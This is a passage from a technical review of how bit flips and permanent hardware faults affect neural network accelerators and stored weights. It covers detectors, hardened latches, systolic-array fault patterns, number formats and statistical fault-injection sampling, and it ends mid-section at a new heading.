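The first remedy is a detector that flags values outside a layer's normal range, since harmful errors tend to be large. In AlexNet with FP16, 80% of the wrong values that led to an SDC lay outside that range, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones. The detector records each layer's range on representative images and adds a 10% margin. At run time, the host processor checks the activations in the global buffer while the accelerator computes the next layer.

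In their introduction, Li and colleagues report 97.84% precision and 92.08% recall for selected networks and formats. Their detailed evaluation gives averages of 90.21% and 92.5%. Recall is the share of SDC-causing faults that the detector catches. They calculate precision as 100% minus the percentage of injected faults that are harmless but set off an alarm, whereas the term usually means the share of alarms that are justified. At 90.21% precision, about 10 in 100 injected faults cause a needless alarm. If one fault in 100 causes an SDC, only about one alarm in twelve is justified.

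That ratio is tolerable because flips are rare and an unnecessary alarm only means repeating one calculation. Alarms on unusual but correct images could be a bigger problem, and neither figure includes them.

The evaluation of the detector left out ConvNet and the two fixed-point formats with 5 integer bits, because erroneous values there rarely fall outside the normal range. It therefore did not cover the only case above the 10 FIT limit. On Eyeriss, the detector reduced the FIT rate from 8.55 to 0.35 with FP32 and from 2.63 to 0.79 with FP16, but both rates were already within the limit.

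The second remedy is to harden latches with extra circuitry, so that a particle is less likely to flip them. Of three designs, the mildest takes 15% more area per latch and makes failures 6.3 times rarer, while the strongest takes 3.5 times the area and makes them a million times rarer. Since only the high-order bits do much harm, a designer can protect those well and leave the others alone. For AlexNet, the best mix of latch designs in a mathematical model cut the datapath's FIT rate 100-fold for about 20% more latch area in FP16 and about 25% more in 16-bit fixed point. Hardening makes sense only once the buffers are protected. On ConvNet, even perfect latches would lower the total FIT rate only from 157.4 to 156.6.

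*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) reviews the study and what followed. It repeats the lower precision figure, 90.2%, and collects estimates from the team's own and later work of how often a low-level fault changes a network's output. Most lie between about 0.1% and 1.6%, although the studies used different fault models. The list does not include ConvNet. Members of the team later developed BinFI and Ranger, which forces out-of-range values back into range instead of only reporting them. According to the retrospective, the work on latches has also influenced commercial chips, but the details are confidential, so outsiders can't check this.

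### A faulty unit in a 3 by 3 systolic array

Many accelerators, including Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), multiply matrices on a *systolic array*, a grid of MAC units in which each unit passes numbers to its neighbours at every clock tick. The damage from a broken unit depends on which numbers move and which stay in place.

In an *output-stationary* array, each unit builds up one output from start to finish, while weights stream in from the top and inputs from the left (Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin, *FORTALESA*, 2025). In a *weight-stationary* array, each unit keeps one weight. Inputs still flow from left to right, but the partial sums move down the columns, and each unit adds one product to the sum from above.

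Take the following multiplication of inputs X by weights W:

```
    X           W           Y
  1 2 0       1 0 2       5 2 2
  3 1 1   ×   2 1 0   =   5 4 7
  0 1 2       0 3 1       2 7 2
```

Suppose the middle unit has a permanent fault, and the bit worth 16 in its sum is stuck at 1.

```
 Outputs stay in place          Partial sums move down

   [ok]  [ok]  [ok]              [ok]  [ok]  [ok]
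                                  |     |     |
   [ok]  [BAD] [ok]              [ok]  [BAD] [ok]
                                  |     |     |
   [ok]  [ok]  [ok]              [ok]  [ok]  [ok]
                                  |     |     |
                                  v     v     v

     5     2     2                5    18*    2
     5    20*    7                5    20*    7
     2     7     2                2    23*    2

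 * wrong value
```

If each output stays in one unit while it is computed, the broken middle unit affects only the middle output, which becomes 20 instead of 4. The other eight values are correct. If the partial sums move between units, all three outputs in the middle column pass through the broken unit, and each is 16 too high.

The gap widens with the size of the matrix, because the chip divides a large multiplication into tiles that fit the array. AlexNet's first layer has 3,025 positions and 96 output maps. An output-stationary array of 256 by 256 units computes this layer in 12 tiles, so one faulty unit corrupts at most 12 of the 290,400 outputs. In a weight-stationary array of the same size, one faulty unit can corrupt all 3,025 values of one map.

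Agarwal, Chan and colleagues (2023) injected stuck-at faults into MAC units in RTL simulation, which models a chip's registers and logic. They tested both arrangements and found that the errors fell into well-defined spatial patterns.

A fault in the arithmetic corrupts only one output, but a fault in the registers that pass numbers along can corrupt several. In an output-stationary array, according to Cherezova and colleagues, a weight with a flipped bit travels down its column and corrupts several outputs there, and an input with a flipped bit does the same along its row.

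In a weight-stationary array, a faulty weight register affects only its own column. Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe (2026), in *FLARE*, write the error in the column's output as e × x, where e is the error in the weight and x is the input to that row, so an input of 0 would mask the fault. If the middle weight in the example changes from 1 to 17, the outputs are off by 32, 16 and 16, because the inputs to that row are 2, 1 and 1.

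Venkatasubramanian and colleagues locate the faulty unit from the size of the output error, which is a multiple of the number fed into that unit's row. If a test feeds the same number into every row, a wrong output identifies the column but not the row. If three rows instead receive 3, 5 and 7, which have no common factors, an error of 80 must come from the second row because only 5 divides it. They calculate that one such test on a 16-bit integer array of up to 256 by 256 units finds the row with more than 98% probability if each column has at most one faulty weight register.

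### Four broken units out of 65,536

A permanent fault affects every input the chip processes. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, modelled a weight-stationary array of 256 by 256 MAC units based on Google's TPU. They simulated it at the level of logic gates and fixed randomly chosen nodes in the arithmetic circuits at 0 or 1, excluding memory and control circuits. They repeated each experiment ten times with faults in different places.

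Four faulty units, about 0.006% of the total, reduced the accuracy of a speech recognition network from 74.13% to 39.69%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the stuck nodes often affected high-order bits and made the network's outputs far too large.

The array's layout helps explain how so few faulty units could do so much damage. Each of the network's hidden layers has 2,000 neurons, which the chip assigns to its 256 columns in turn, so each column computes seven or eight neurons per layer. Faults in four different columns therefore corrupt about 31 neurons in every hidden layer, for every input.

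Zhang and colleagues add a bypass to each unit, which increases the array's area by about 9%. When factory tests find a faulty unit, the partial sum skips it. This has the same effect on the network as setting all the weights assigned to that unit to 0, which is known as *pruning*. Loading a weight of 0 into the faulty unit would not be enough, because the sum would still pass through the broken circuit.

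Pruning alone kept the accuracy of the speech network and of a digit classifier almost unchanged with up to 25% of units faulty. AlexNet lost accuracy at much lower fault rates because each faulty unit removes an entire slice of a convolution filter. Retraining the remaining weights recovered most of the loss. With half of all units faulty, the retrained speech network was 0.1% below its original accuracy and the retrained AlexNet was 8% below. The abstract describes the loss at this fault rate as negligible, which is fair for the speech network but not for AlexNet.

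Retraining AlexNet took about an hour per chip, or 12 minutes with fewer passes through the data, which slightly lowered accuracy at a 25% fault rate. The manufacturer would have to repeat this for every chip, because each has its own pattern of defects. The method also requires knowing where the faults are, so it suits manufacturing defects better than latent defects that appear later in data centres. Tests like those of Venkatasubramanian and colleagues could locate faults in weight registers, but not the arithmetic faults that Zhang and colleagues injected.

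### Circuit-level injection in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have injected one-off flips into individual registers of simulated arrays. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) tested a weight-stationary array with 8-bit weights and inputs. Flips in the 8-bit registers almost never changed the predicted class. The 32-bit accumulators, which add up the partial results of each column, were the most vulnerable part. Up to about 25% of flips there caused a misclassification in a three-layer digit classifier.

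The limited range of INT8 protects the stored numbers but not the sums, which build up in wider accumulators. The chip rounds and clips each sum to 8 bits at the end, which removes some errors, but a flip in a high bit of the accumulator can still push the result to the edge of the 8-bit range. An accumulator also holds its value for longer than the other registers, so a particle has more time to hit it.

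The accumulator figure was only about 2.5% for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the same digits, and about 30% for a version of LeNet trained on colour pictures. Jonckers and colleagues attribute LeNet's lower figure on the digits to its greater redundancy, and the colour version's higher figure to its lower accuracy, 70.8% against 98.6%. Both explanations are plausible, but the three networks differ in several ways, so comparing them can't confirm either one.

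Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, tested much larger networks. They simulated at register level only the tile containing the fault and ran the rest of the network in PyTorch, which took on average 6% longer than injecting in software alone. They injected nearly 42 million flips into ten INT8 image classifiers on an output-stationary array of 8 by 8 units. On average, 0.55% of the flips changed the top class, ranging from 0.11% for one of the largest networks to 1.00% for the smallest. Software-only injection on the same networks averaged 2.98%, because it skips the masking that happens in the hardware. The simulation covers only the array and not the larger buffers around it, which dominated the failure rate of Eyeriss.

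The study also includes control signals, which Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues left out. Each unit in this array has a control bit that makes it pass its sum to the unit below. The bit should be 1 only when the array loads starting values or empties its results. If it flips to 1 during a calculation, the unit overwrites its own sum with the one from above and passes the faulty signal down, and every unit below it does the same. A single flip can thus corrupt a whole column, even though the outputs are supposed to stay in place. Flips in the top rows do the most damage because they have the most units below them.

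## Single bit flips in stored weights: the 2019 study of image classifiers

A trained network can lose many of its weights to pruning and still classify well, so engineers expected accuracy to fall gradually as memory errors accumulate. In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested this on six trained networks, five for images and one for spoken digits. They flipped randomly chosen bits in the stored weights and raised the bit error rate, the probability that any given bit is wrong, in steps.

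With weights stored in a 16-bit fixed-point format (3 integer and 13 fraction bits), accuracy held until the bit error rate reached a threshold, then declined slowly, and finally collapsed. The threshold ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16, a large ImageNet classifier, to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a small digit classifier. VGG16 has about 135 million weights, or 2.2 billion bits, so its threshold is about nine wrong bits in the whole network. The digit classifier's threshold is about 58 wrong bits.

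The decline was gradual in fully connected and recurrent layers and steeper in convolutional ones. Within one network, the tolerable error rate differed between layers by a factor of up to 2,781. In the two ImageNet networks, activations tolerated error rates up to 50 times higher than weights did. Reagen and colleagues attribute this to convolutions reusing each weight across the whole picture. Their simulation differed by 12% on average from a real chip running a small digit classifier.

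These curves are averages over many random fault patterns. At an error rate of 10⁻³, the small convolutional digit classifier misread an average of 12.2% of digits over 100 patterns, but the median was only 6.8% because a minority of patterns caused much of the misclassification.

### Flipping one bit at a time

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, looked for the individual flips responsible for such damage. They flipped one bit at a time in networks with FP32 weights and measured the accuracy on a set of test images after each flip. Their measure is the relative accuracy drop (RAD):

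RAD = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The 2019 study calls a parameter (a weight, an offset or a normalization constant) vulnerable if at least one of its bits causes a relative accuracy drop (RAD) above 0.1 when flipped. For a network that starts at 80% accuracy, this means a fall to below 72%.

Hong and colleagues ran the complete test on only the eight digit classifiers among their 19 models. The test would have taken about 942 days for VGG16, so they tested fewer bits, parameters and images for the larger models.

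| Test images | Models | Bits flipped | Parameters tested | Images per flip | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8 | all 32 | all | 10,000 | 45–51%; 99% in one model |
| CIFAR10 (small colour pictures, ten classes) | 6 | exponent bits | all | 1,000 | 41–47% |
| ImageNet | 5 | top exponent bit | 20,000 at random, five times | 5,000 | 41–49% |

Most of the accuracy drops are far larger than the 10% threshold. In three of the ImageNet networks, the share of vulnerable parameters hardly changed when the threshold was raised to a RAD of 0.8. According to the paper's introduction, all 19 models have a parameter that can cause a drop of over 90%, but according to the abstract, only most of them do. The abstract is safer to rely on because a CIFAR10 network that gives the same answer for every picture is still right 10% of the time, which for these models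 is a drop of at most 89%.

### Why about half the parameters are vulnerable

Nearly all the damage comes from flips in the top exponent bit, bit 30. In the CIFAR10 version of AlexNet, 1,185,964 damaging flips were spread over 1,185,957 parameters, so almost every vulnerable parameter had exactly one damaging bit, usually bit 30. In the five models that Hong and colleagues analysed for direction, all the damaging flips went from 0 to 1.

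The top exponent bit is 0 in any weight between −2 and 2. In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) found only two weights outside that range in four pretrained ImageNet networks. This bit can therefore flip from 0 to 1 in nearly every weight, but only about half of the parameters are vulnerable.

The difference is due to the sign of the weight. A huge negative weight usually produces huge negative sums, which ReLU sets to zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in a digit classifier with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

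Negative weights were also vulnerable in the first and last layers of LeNet. The last layer has no ReLU after it to set negative outputs to zero. Hong and colleagues suggest that a wrong weight in the first layer acts like a corrupted input. Another possible reason is that image software often shifts pixel values so that some are negative, and a negative weight times a negative pixel gives a positive product. Later layers receive their inputs from a ReLU, so these are never negative.

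Doubling the width of the layers left the share of vulnerable parameters almost unchanged, at 50.2% and 50.0% in two classifiers of digits, so the number of vulnerable parameters grows with the network. Dropout and batch normalization, two common training techniques, made the weights smaller but lowered the vulnerable share by at most 6.3 percentage points. Smaller weights give little protection because a flip can multiply a weight by 3.4 × 10³⁸. When the network is in use, batch normalization also relies on averages and variances stored from training, so it doesn't react to an abnormal value as AlexNet's local response normalization does. Flips in those stored values did negligible harm.

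Limiting the activations worked much better. Training a digit classifier with ReLU6, which caps activations at 6, reduced the share of vulnerable parameters from 50.2% to 1.4%. Putting ReLU6 into an already trained AlexNet reduced the share from 47.3% to 2.8%, but accuracy fell from 56.5% to 39.8%. Hong and colleagues then set each layer's limit to the largest activation they observed there. This preserved AlexNet's accuracy but left 5.3% of its parameters vulnerable. The same method left 12.1% vulnerable in VGG16.

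A later experiment by Azziz, Ruospo and colleagues (2025), reported in *Bi-LORD*, supports the main pattern. They injected 600 faults into each bit position of an FP32 LeNet. At least half of the flips in bit 30 reduced accuracy significantly. Flips in the next four exponent bits shrink a weight almost to zero, and most of them had no effect on accuracy. They also tested 32-bit posits, a format with a variable-length exponent, where flips in the top two bits caused most of the damage.

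### Average flips and worst flips

In VGG16, flipping the top exponent bit caused a RAD above 0.1 for 42.1% of the sampled parameters. Since a random flip hits that bit only one time in 32, Hong and colleagues estimate that it has at least a 1.3% chance of causing this much damage. The complete test of LeNet gives a similar figure of 1.5%, with 28,902 damaging flips among 1.97 million bits.

The gradual degradation that Reagen and colleagues measured doesn't contradict the 2019 results, mainly because they averaged over random errors, whereas Hong and colleagues looked for the most damaging bit flip in each parameter.

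The number format also matters because the fixed-point weights in *Ares* have no exponent, so a flip can change a weight by only a few units. At VGG16's threshold of 4 × 10⁻⁹, an FP32 copy of the network would contain about 18 wrong bits. If each had a 1.3% chance of causing serious damage, roughly one copy in five would lose more than 10% of its accuracy. The thresholds from *Ares* therefore can't be applied to floating-point networks.

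*The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) reports that deliberately chosen flips do far more damage than random ones even in integer formats, where about 13 chosen flips were enough to bring a classifier's accuracy close to zero.

### The expected error in integer and floating-point weights

Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable parameters in an 8-bit version of LeNet, compared with 49% in the FP32 original. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) derive the advantage of integers mathematically in *From Arithmetic to Logic*. They assume that each stored bit flips independently with probability p and calculate the expected squared error of one weighted sum, y = Σ wᵢxᵢ.

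An integer weight with B bits is a sum of place values Vₖ, which are 1, 2, 4 and so on, except that the sign bit counts as −2ᴮ⁻¹. If bit k currently has the value bₖ, flipping it changes the weight by (1 − 2bₖ)Vₖ. The place values add up to −1, so the average change is

E[Δw] = p Σ (1 − 2bₖ)Vₖ = −p(1 + 2w)

Because the bits flip independently, their variances add:

Var(Δw) = p(1 − p) Σ Vₖ² = p(1 − p)(4ᴮ − 1)/3

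The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the average. For the whole sum this gives

E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × Σ xᵢ² + p² (Σ xᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

Flipping exponent bit j of a floating-point weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and the squared error grows with the square of that factor. The top exponent bit is j = 4 in FP16 and j = 7 in FP32. If each bit flips with probability p, the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 adds about 10⁹ × p to the expected squared error in FP16 and about 3 × 10⁷⁶ × p in FP32. In INT8 with a range from −1 to 1, all eight bits together add about 1.3 × p.

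Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision is generally better, but their formula doesn't show this when comparing integer formats. The factor 4ᴮ applies to the stored whole numbers, which the network multiplies by a scale factor. With the range fixed at −1 to 1, the error variance per weight is about 1.33 × p for 8 bits and 1.25 × p for 2 bits. For binary weights, which are either −1 or 1, it is about 4 × p. Binary weights may still do better in practice because they are all at the ends of the range, so the error is smaller relative to a typical weight.

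Quantized networks usually also store one scale factor for each layer as a floating-point number, and a flip in its exponent can distort the whole layer. Such a flip is rare because, in a layer with 200,000 INT8 weights, only about one bit in 40,000 belongs to the scale factor or the stored zero point.

### Precision, width, depth and sparsity in small networks

To test the theory, Bacellar and colleagues used small, fully connected networks for images, spoken keywords and machine sounds. The standard version had FP32 weights, ReLU and one hidden layer of 256 neurons. They varied one property of this network at a time and ran about 100 random fault patterns at each error rate.

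FP32 and FP16 networks both collapsed at an error rate of about 10⁻⁵, while binary networks remained usable up to about 10⁻³. The standard network for digit images has about 203,000 weights, so at 10⁻⁵ about two of them have a flipped top exponent bit. FP16 and FP32 both have one such bit per weight, which would explain why they failed at about the same error rate. Their expected squared errors differ enormously, but making a wrong value larger changes little once it dominates a neuron's weighted sum.

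Wider networks did worse. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 was unaffected. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to the second term of their formula, which grows with the square of the number of inputs. But that term also contains p², which makes it very small at this error rate. A simpler explanation is that the wide network has 16 times as many weights, so at the same error rate about eight of its top exponent bits would flip, compared with 0.5 in the narrow one.

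The same problem affects the test of depth. In the theory, each layer adds an error ν and multiplies the squared error it receives by λ², so after L layers the total is

ν (1 − λ²ᴸ) / (1 − λ²)

The total levels off if λ is below 1 and grows exponentially if λ is above 1. Deeper networks failed earlier in the experiment, but they also had more weights in which a bit could flip.

The explanation based on activation functions fits the evidence better. A step function outputs only 0 or 1, so an error changes its output only if it changes the sign of the sum, whereas ReLU's output can change even when the sign stays the same. ReLU networks failed first and step-function networks last, which is consistent with the effect of ReLU6 in the 2019 study.

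Sparse networks, in which over 90% of the weights are zero, also withstood bit flips better than dense ones. In this comparison, Bacellar and colleagues held total storage constant, so the number of flips was about the same. However, Breier and colleagues cite a study in which pruning an AlexNet-like network made it more sensitive to bit flips. Pruning a given network reduces its redundancy, while a sparse network that takes up as much storage as a dense one can have more neurons to compensate.

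The most resistant design replaced weights with small lookup tables of single bits. Flipping a bit in a table with K binary inputs changes the output for only one of the 2ᴷ input patterns. These networks lost about 2% accuracy when 10% of their bits were flipped, whereas convolutional networks with floating-point weights fell to chance accuracy when 1% were flipped. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables alone can't yet replace large convolutional networks or language models.

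### Exponent width and other format comparisons

Haripriya and Tudu's *Fault Robustness of Custom Floating-Point and Integer Formats* (ICML 2026) compared fourteen formats under random multi-bit memory faults, using the same three image networks and three image datasets. It found that the width of the exponent field affected the sensitivity of floating-point formats most. The table shows the three 16-bit formats.

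| Format | Exponent bits | Average worst-case accuracy loss from exponent faults |
|---|---|---|
| E4M11 | 4 | 6.1% |
| FP16 | 5 | 34.6% |
| BF16 | 8 | 36.2% |

The loss rises steeply from four exponent bits to five and then hardly at all. Flipping the top exponent bit raises a weight of 0.02 to only about 5 in E4M11 and E4M3, but to about 1,300 in FP16. A weight of 1,300 is probably enough to outweigh the other terms in the sum, so the far larger errors in BF16 add little to the loss.

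Without faults, E4M11 was only 0.23% less accurate than FP32 on average. INT8 avoids exponent errors, but it represents the weights less precisely and lost more accuracy on the harder tasks. Haripriya and Tudu therefore recommend E4M11, although a chip would need circuits that support it.

Breier and colleagues induced faults physically. They loaded 4 megabytes of a network's weights at a time into a memory chip without error correction, exposed the chip to one electromagnetic pulse, and ran the network with the corrupted weights. They used the same chip, pulse and amount of memory for FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4, but the number of affected weights differed because 4 megabytes hold about one million FP32 weights or four million INT8 weights. A pulse could corrupt about 15% of the bytes, far more than a single bit flip.

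The faults reduced nearly all the floating-point networks to chance accuracy. The integer networks did better, though their accuracy depended on where the fault occurred. INT8 VGG-11 had an accuracy of 68.2% without faults, compared with 0.15% after a pulse to the first block of weights, 68.1% after one to a middle block and 54.1% after one to the last. The abstract's figure of around 70% for this network therefore applies only to the middle blocks. The accuracy of INT8 ResNet-50 fell to 5.2% even when the fault was in the middle.

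The type of fault also favoured integers. The pulse often set whole bytes to 11111111 or 11111110. In a floating-point weight, this fills most or all of the exponent with 1s and produces an enormous number or a NaN. In INT8, the same bytes represent −1 and −2, which are close to zero on a scale that runs to 127. Random bit flips would probably have made the gap between the formats smaller.

Integer formats can lose their advantage over floating point if the top exponent bit never flips. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh assumed this, so no fault could raise a weight to 2 or more. They also scaled up each layer's weights before storage and scaled them down after reading, which shrinks many of the errors. At an error rate of 10⁻³, ResNet-50 reached 53.8% accuracy in FP32 and 59.9% in FP16, down from 76.2%. The 8-bit fixed-point networks, which had no protected bit, failed more often at that rate, so Fuengfusin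 and Tamukoh tested them at 10⁻⁴ instead.

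## How many injections are enough: sampling tested against exhaustive campaigns

Hong and colleagues could flip every bit only in their smallest networks, and larger networks have many more bits to flip. ResNet-20, a small convolutional classifier for CIFAR10 images, has 268,346 weights, which in FP32 means 8,587,072 possible single-bit flips. A language model with 7 billion FP16 weights has 112 billion, and testing them all at one second per flip would take about 3,500 years. Researchers therefore inject a random sample of faults and estimate the overall rate from it.

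### The sample-size formula

The usual formula for the size of the sample comes from Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, who developed it for integrated circuits:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults and n is the number to inject. The margin of error is e, and p is the share of faults the researchers expect to be critical. The constant t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. At 99% confidence, if the researchers repeated the campaign many times, about 99% of the estimates would fall within e of the true rate.

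The formula follows from how much a sampled share varies by chance. If a share p of all faults is critical, the share in n random injections typically differs from p by √(p(1 − p)/n), and t times that amount is the margin of error. Setting the margin equal to e gives n = t²p(1 − p)/e². The terms with N reduce this number when the sample covers a large part of all possible faults.

Since nobody knows p in advance, the cautious choice is 0.5, which makes p(1 − p) as large as it can be. For a very large N and a margin of 1 percentage point, the formula gives:

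- 95% confidence: 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604 injections
- 99% confidence: 2.58² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 16,641 injections

The number of injections needed hardly depends on the size of the network. At 99% confidence, a list of 17 million faults requires 16,625 injections, and a list of 112 billion requires 16,641.

However, the margin is in percentage points, so it can be larger than the rate itself. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an estimate of 0.16% with a margin of 5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.16%. The cautious choice of p partly offsets this. If the true rate is about 1%, 16,641 injections actually give a margin of about 0.2 points.

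### Sampling by network, layer and bit

*Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) tests the formula on neural networks by comparing samples with the exact results of injecting every fault. The researchers fixed each bit of each weight at 0 and then at 1, which gave 17,174,144 faults in ResNet-20 and 141,029,376 in MobileNetV2, a classifier with 2.2 million weights. Injecting them all and running 10,000 test images for each fault took 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 days for MobileNetV2.

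The exact rates of critical faults were 1.16% for ResNet-20 and 1.11% for MobileNetV2, according to the 2025 follow-up. For bit flips, the rates would be about twice as high, because half of these stuck-at faults change nothing.

A random sample of 16,625 faults is large enough to estimate the rate for ResNet-20 as a whole, but too small to give reliable estimates for individual layers or bit positions. The injections are spread across layers in proportion to their size, so the first layer, with 432 weights, receives 27, fewer than one for each of the 32 bit positions. With 27 injections and p = 0.5, the margin of error for that layer is about 25 percentage points. A ranking of layers or bits from such a sample would be largely due to chance.

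Ruospo and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the sample-size formula's assumption that every injection has the same probability of causing a failure. Because that probability varies between layers and bits, they conclude that the formula applies only to the network as a whole or to groups of similar faults. This overstates the harm of unequal probabilities. A large enough random sample from a layer gives a valid average for that layer even if its bits differ greatly. For their smallest groups, they assume that faults in the same bit position and layer are equally likely to be critical, but in Hong and colleagues' tests the outcome also depended on the sign of the weight.

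Their practical advice is still sound. Anyone who wants a result for each layer or each bit has to apply the formula to each one separately. They compared four schemes, all designed for a margin of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence. The margins in the table are in percentage points, averaged over the layers.

| Scheme | Formula applied to | ResNet-20: injections | ResNet-20: margin | MobileNetV2: injections | MobileNetV2: margin |
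|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-wise | the whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 | 16,639 | 3.28 |
| Layer-wise | each layer | 307,650 | 0.19 | 838,988 | 0.01 |
| Bit-wise ("data-unaware") | each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 0.06 | 14,894,400 | 0.001 |
| Data-aware | the same groups, with p estimated from the weights | 207,837 | 0.08 | 778,951 | 0.008 |

Of the four sampling schemes, only the network-wise one missed the 1-point target for single layers. In MobileNetV2, the data-aware estimates also followed the exact differences between layers, unlike the network-wise ones.

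The last three margins for MobileNetV2 look too small, though. The layer-wise scheme injects about 15,500 faults per layer, which should give a margin of about 0.2 points at a critical rate of around 1%, as it does for ResNet-20. So the comparison between schemes is more reliable for ResNet-20.

The bit-wise scheme requires a large number of injections because it divides the faults into many small groups, and a small group has to be sampled almost completely. In ResNet-20's first layer, each bit position has 864 possible faults, and the formula requires 821 of them. Over the whole network, the scheme requires injecting 28% of all possible faults.

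### Estimating in advance which bits matter

The data-aware scheme saves most of these injections by replacing p = 0.5 with an estimate for each bit position. It assumes that the more a flip changes a weight, the more likely it is to be critical. For bit i, the average change is

D(i) = f₀(i) × D₀→₁(i) + f₁(i) × D₁→₀(i)

where f₀ and f₁ are the shares of weights in which the bit is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are the average changes from flipping it in each direction. Ruospo and colleagues rescale these values to run from 0 to 0.5 and use the result as p. A bit with p = 0.001 needs only about 66 injections for a 1-point margin, instead of 16,641.

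Most of the sample then goes to the top exponent bit. In each of ResNet-20's five largest layers, a bit position with p = 0.5 requires 13,577 injections. The data-aware total for such a layer is 16,563, so this one bit must account for about four-fifths of the total. Concentrating injections this way makes the scheme more precise than layer-wise sampling, even with fewer injections, because faults in the low bits nearly always have the same outcome and repeating them adds little information.

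The exhaustive results support the assumption for the low-order bits. The 2025 follow-up reports no critical faults in the lowest 20 bits of ResNet-20's weights or the lowest 23 bits of MobileNetV2's. It reports a critical fault rate "close to 50%" for the top exponent bit, but this can't be right if the overall rates are correct, because even if every critical fault were in that bit, its rate would be 37% in ResNet-20 and 36% in MobileNetV2.

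The savings depend on FP32, where flips in different bits change a weight by very different amounts. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks with fixed-point weights, including one with 6-bit weights in which a flip changes a value by at most 2. It found that data-aware sampling missed many of the sensitive bits and that BinFI's binary search missed some as well. This is only partly a fair criticism of sampling, since a sample is meant to estimate how many faults are critical and will always miss most of the individual ones. But the estimates of p are clearly less useful in narrow integer formats.

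*TreeFI* divides the faults further, by the value that the flip corrupts. It splits the values in each layer into intervals, at most about 15 per bit position, within which a flip has a similar effect on the value. The number of injections in an interval is proportional to

W × √(r(1 − r))

where W is the share of values in the interval and r is a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the size of the change. Common intervals with uncertain outcomes get the most injections.

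ResNet8 is small enough that the researchers could inject every possible activation fault on 5,000 images, and TreeFI's estimates were closer to the exact rates than data-aware sampling's were. Across all their networks, TreeFI needed on average 44.9 times fewer injections for activations and 11.2 times fewer for weights. The risk score is a guess made before any injection. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every interval receives some injections and the results are weighted by W.

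Another way to reduce the number of injections is to measure p during the campaign. In one ResNet-20 example, Ruospo and colleagues began with a margin of 5 points, which required 670 injections, and found a critical rate of 1.32%. Using that value as p, they calculated that 206 more injections would bring the margin below 1 point. Ten such campaigns averaged 980 injections instead of 16,625.

The two sample sizes don't give the same precision. The example ended with an estimate of 1.28% and a margin of 0.98 points, so the true rate could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 2.3%. The larger sample would have had a margin of about 0.2 points. The iterative method needed about 70,000 injections for a margin of 0.1 points and 5.3 million, nearly a third of all possible faults, for a margin of 0.01 points.

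### Faults too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose one flip in 100,000 is catastrophic. The probability that 9,604 random injections include none of these flips is

(1 − 0.00001)⁹⁶⁰⁴ ≈ 0.91

About 91% of such campaigns would find no catastrophic flips, even though a model with 112 billion possible flips would contain more than a million of them.

A campaign with no catastrophic results can only set an upper limit on their rate. At 95% confidence, the limit r after n injections is the solution to (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately 3/n. For 9,604 injections, the limit is about 0.03%, so up to 35 million of the possible flips in the same model could be catastrophic. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 injections without a catastrophic result.

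The iterative method calculates the margin from the observed rate, so if the first round finds no critical faults, the calculated margin is exactly 0 and the campaign stops. With a starting margin of 3 points, the first round has about 1,850 injections, and the true rate could still be as high as 0.16%. That is 16 times the strictest margin the 2025 study aimed for, 0.01 points.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in the INT8 weights of the language model OPT-125M at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, repeating the test with 500 random seeds. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 runs (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. With 500 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such collapses is roughly 3.6% to 7.5%. Most runs stayed close to the normal perplexity, so anyone judging from a typical run would have concluded that the model tolerates this error rate.

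Liu and Chen injected the faults into the linear layers of OPT-125M, which have about 85 million weights, so this error rate flips around 200,000 bits in each run. They took several of the collapsed runs, narrowed down the set of flipped bits and replayed the remaining faults one by one. Some of these flips made the model collapse on their own.

If each of the 26 collapses came from a single flip, about one flip in 4 million would be catastrophic, or some 180 bits in all the linear layers. This estimate is rough because Liu and Chen traced only some of the collapses, and others may have needed several flips together. At that rate, a campaign of 9,604 single flips would have a 99.7% chance of missing every catastrophic bit. Flipping many bits at once takes far fewer runs to detect them, since each run without a collapse makes it unlikely that any of its 200,000 flips is catastrophic by itself.

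To collect examples of rare failures, researchers use directed methods such as BinFI or the Bayesian search that later sections describe for driving software.

### Many test images, one fault

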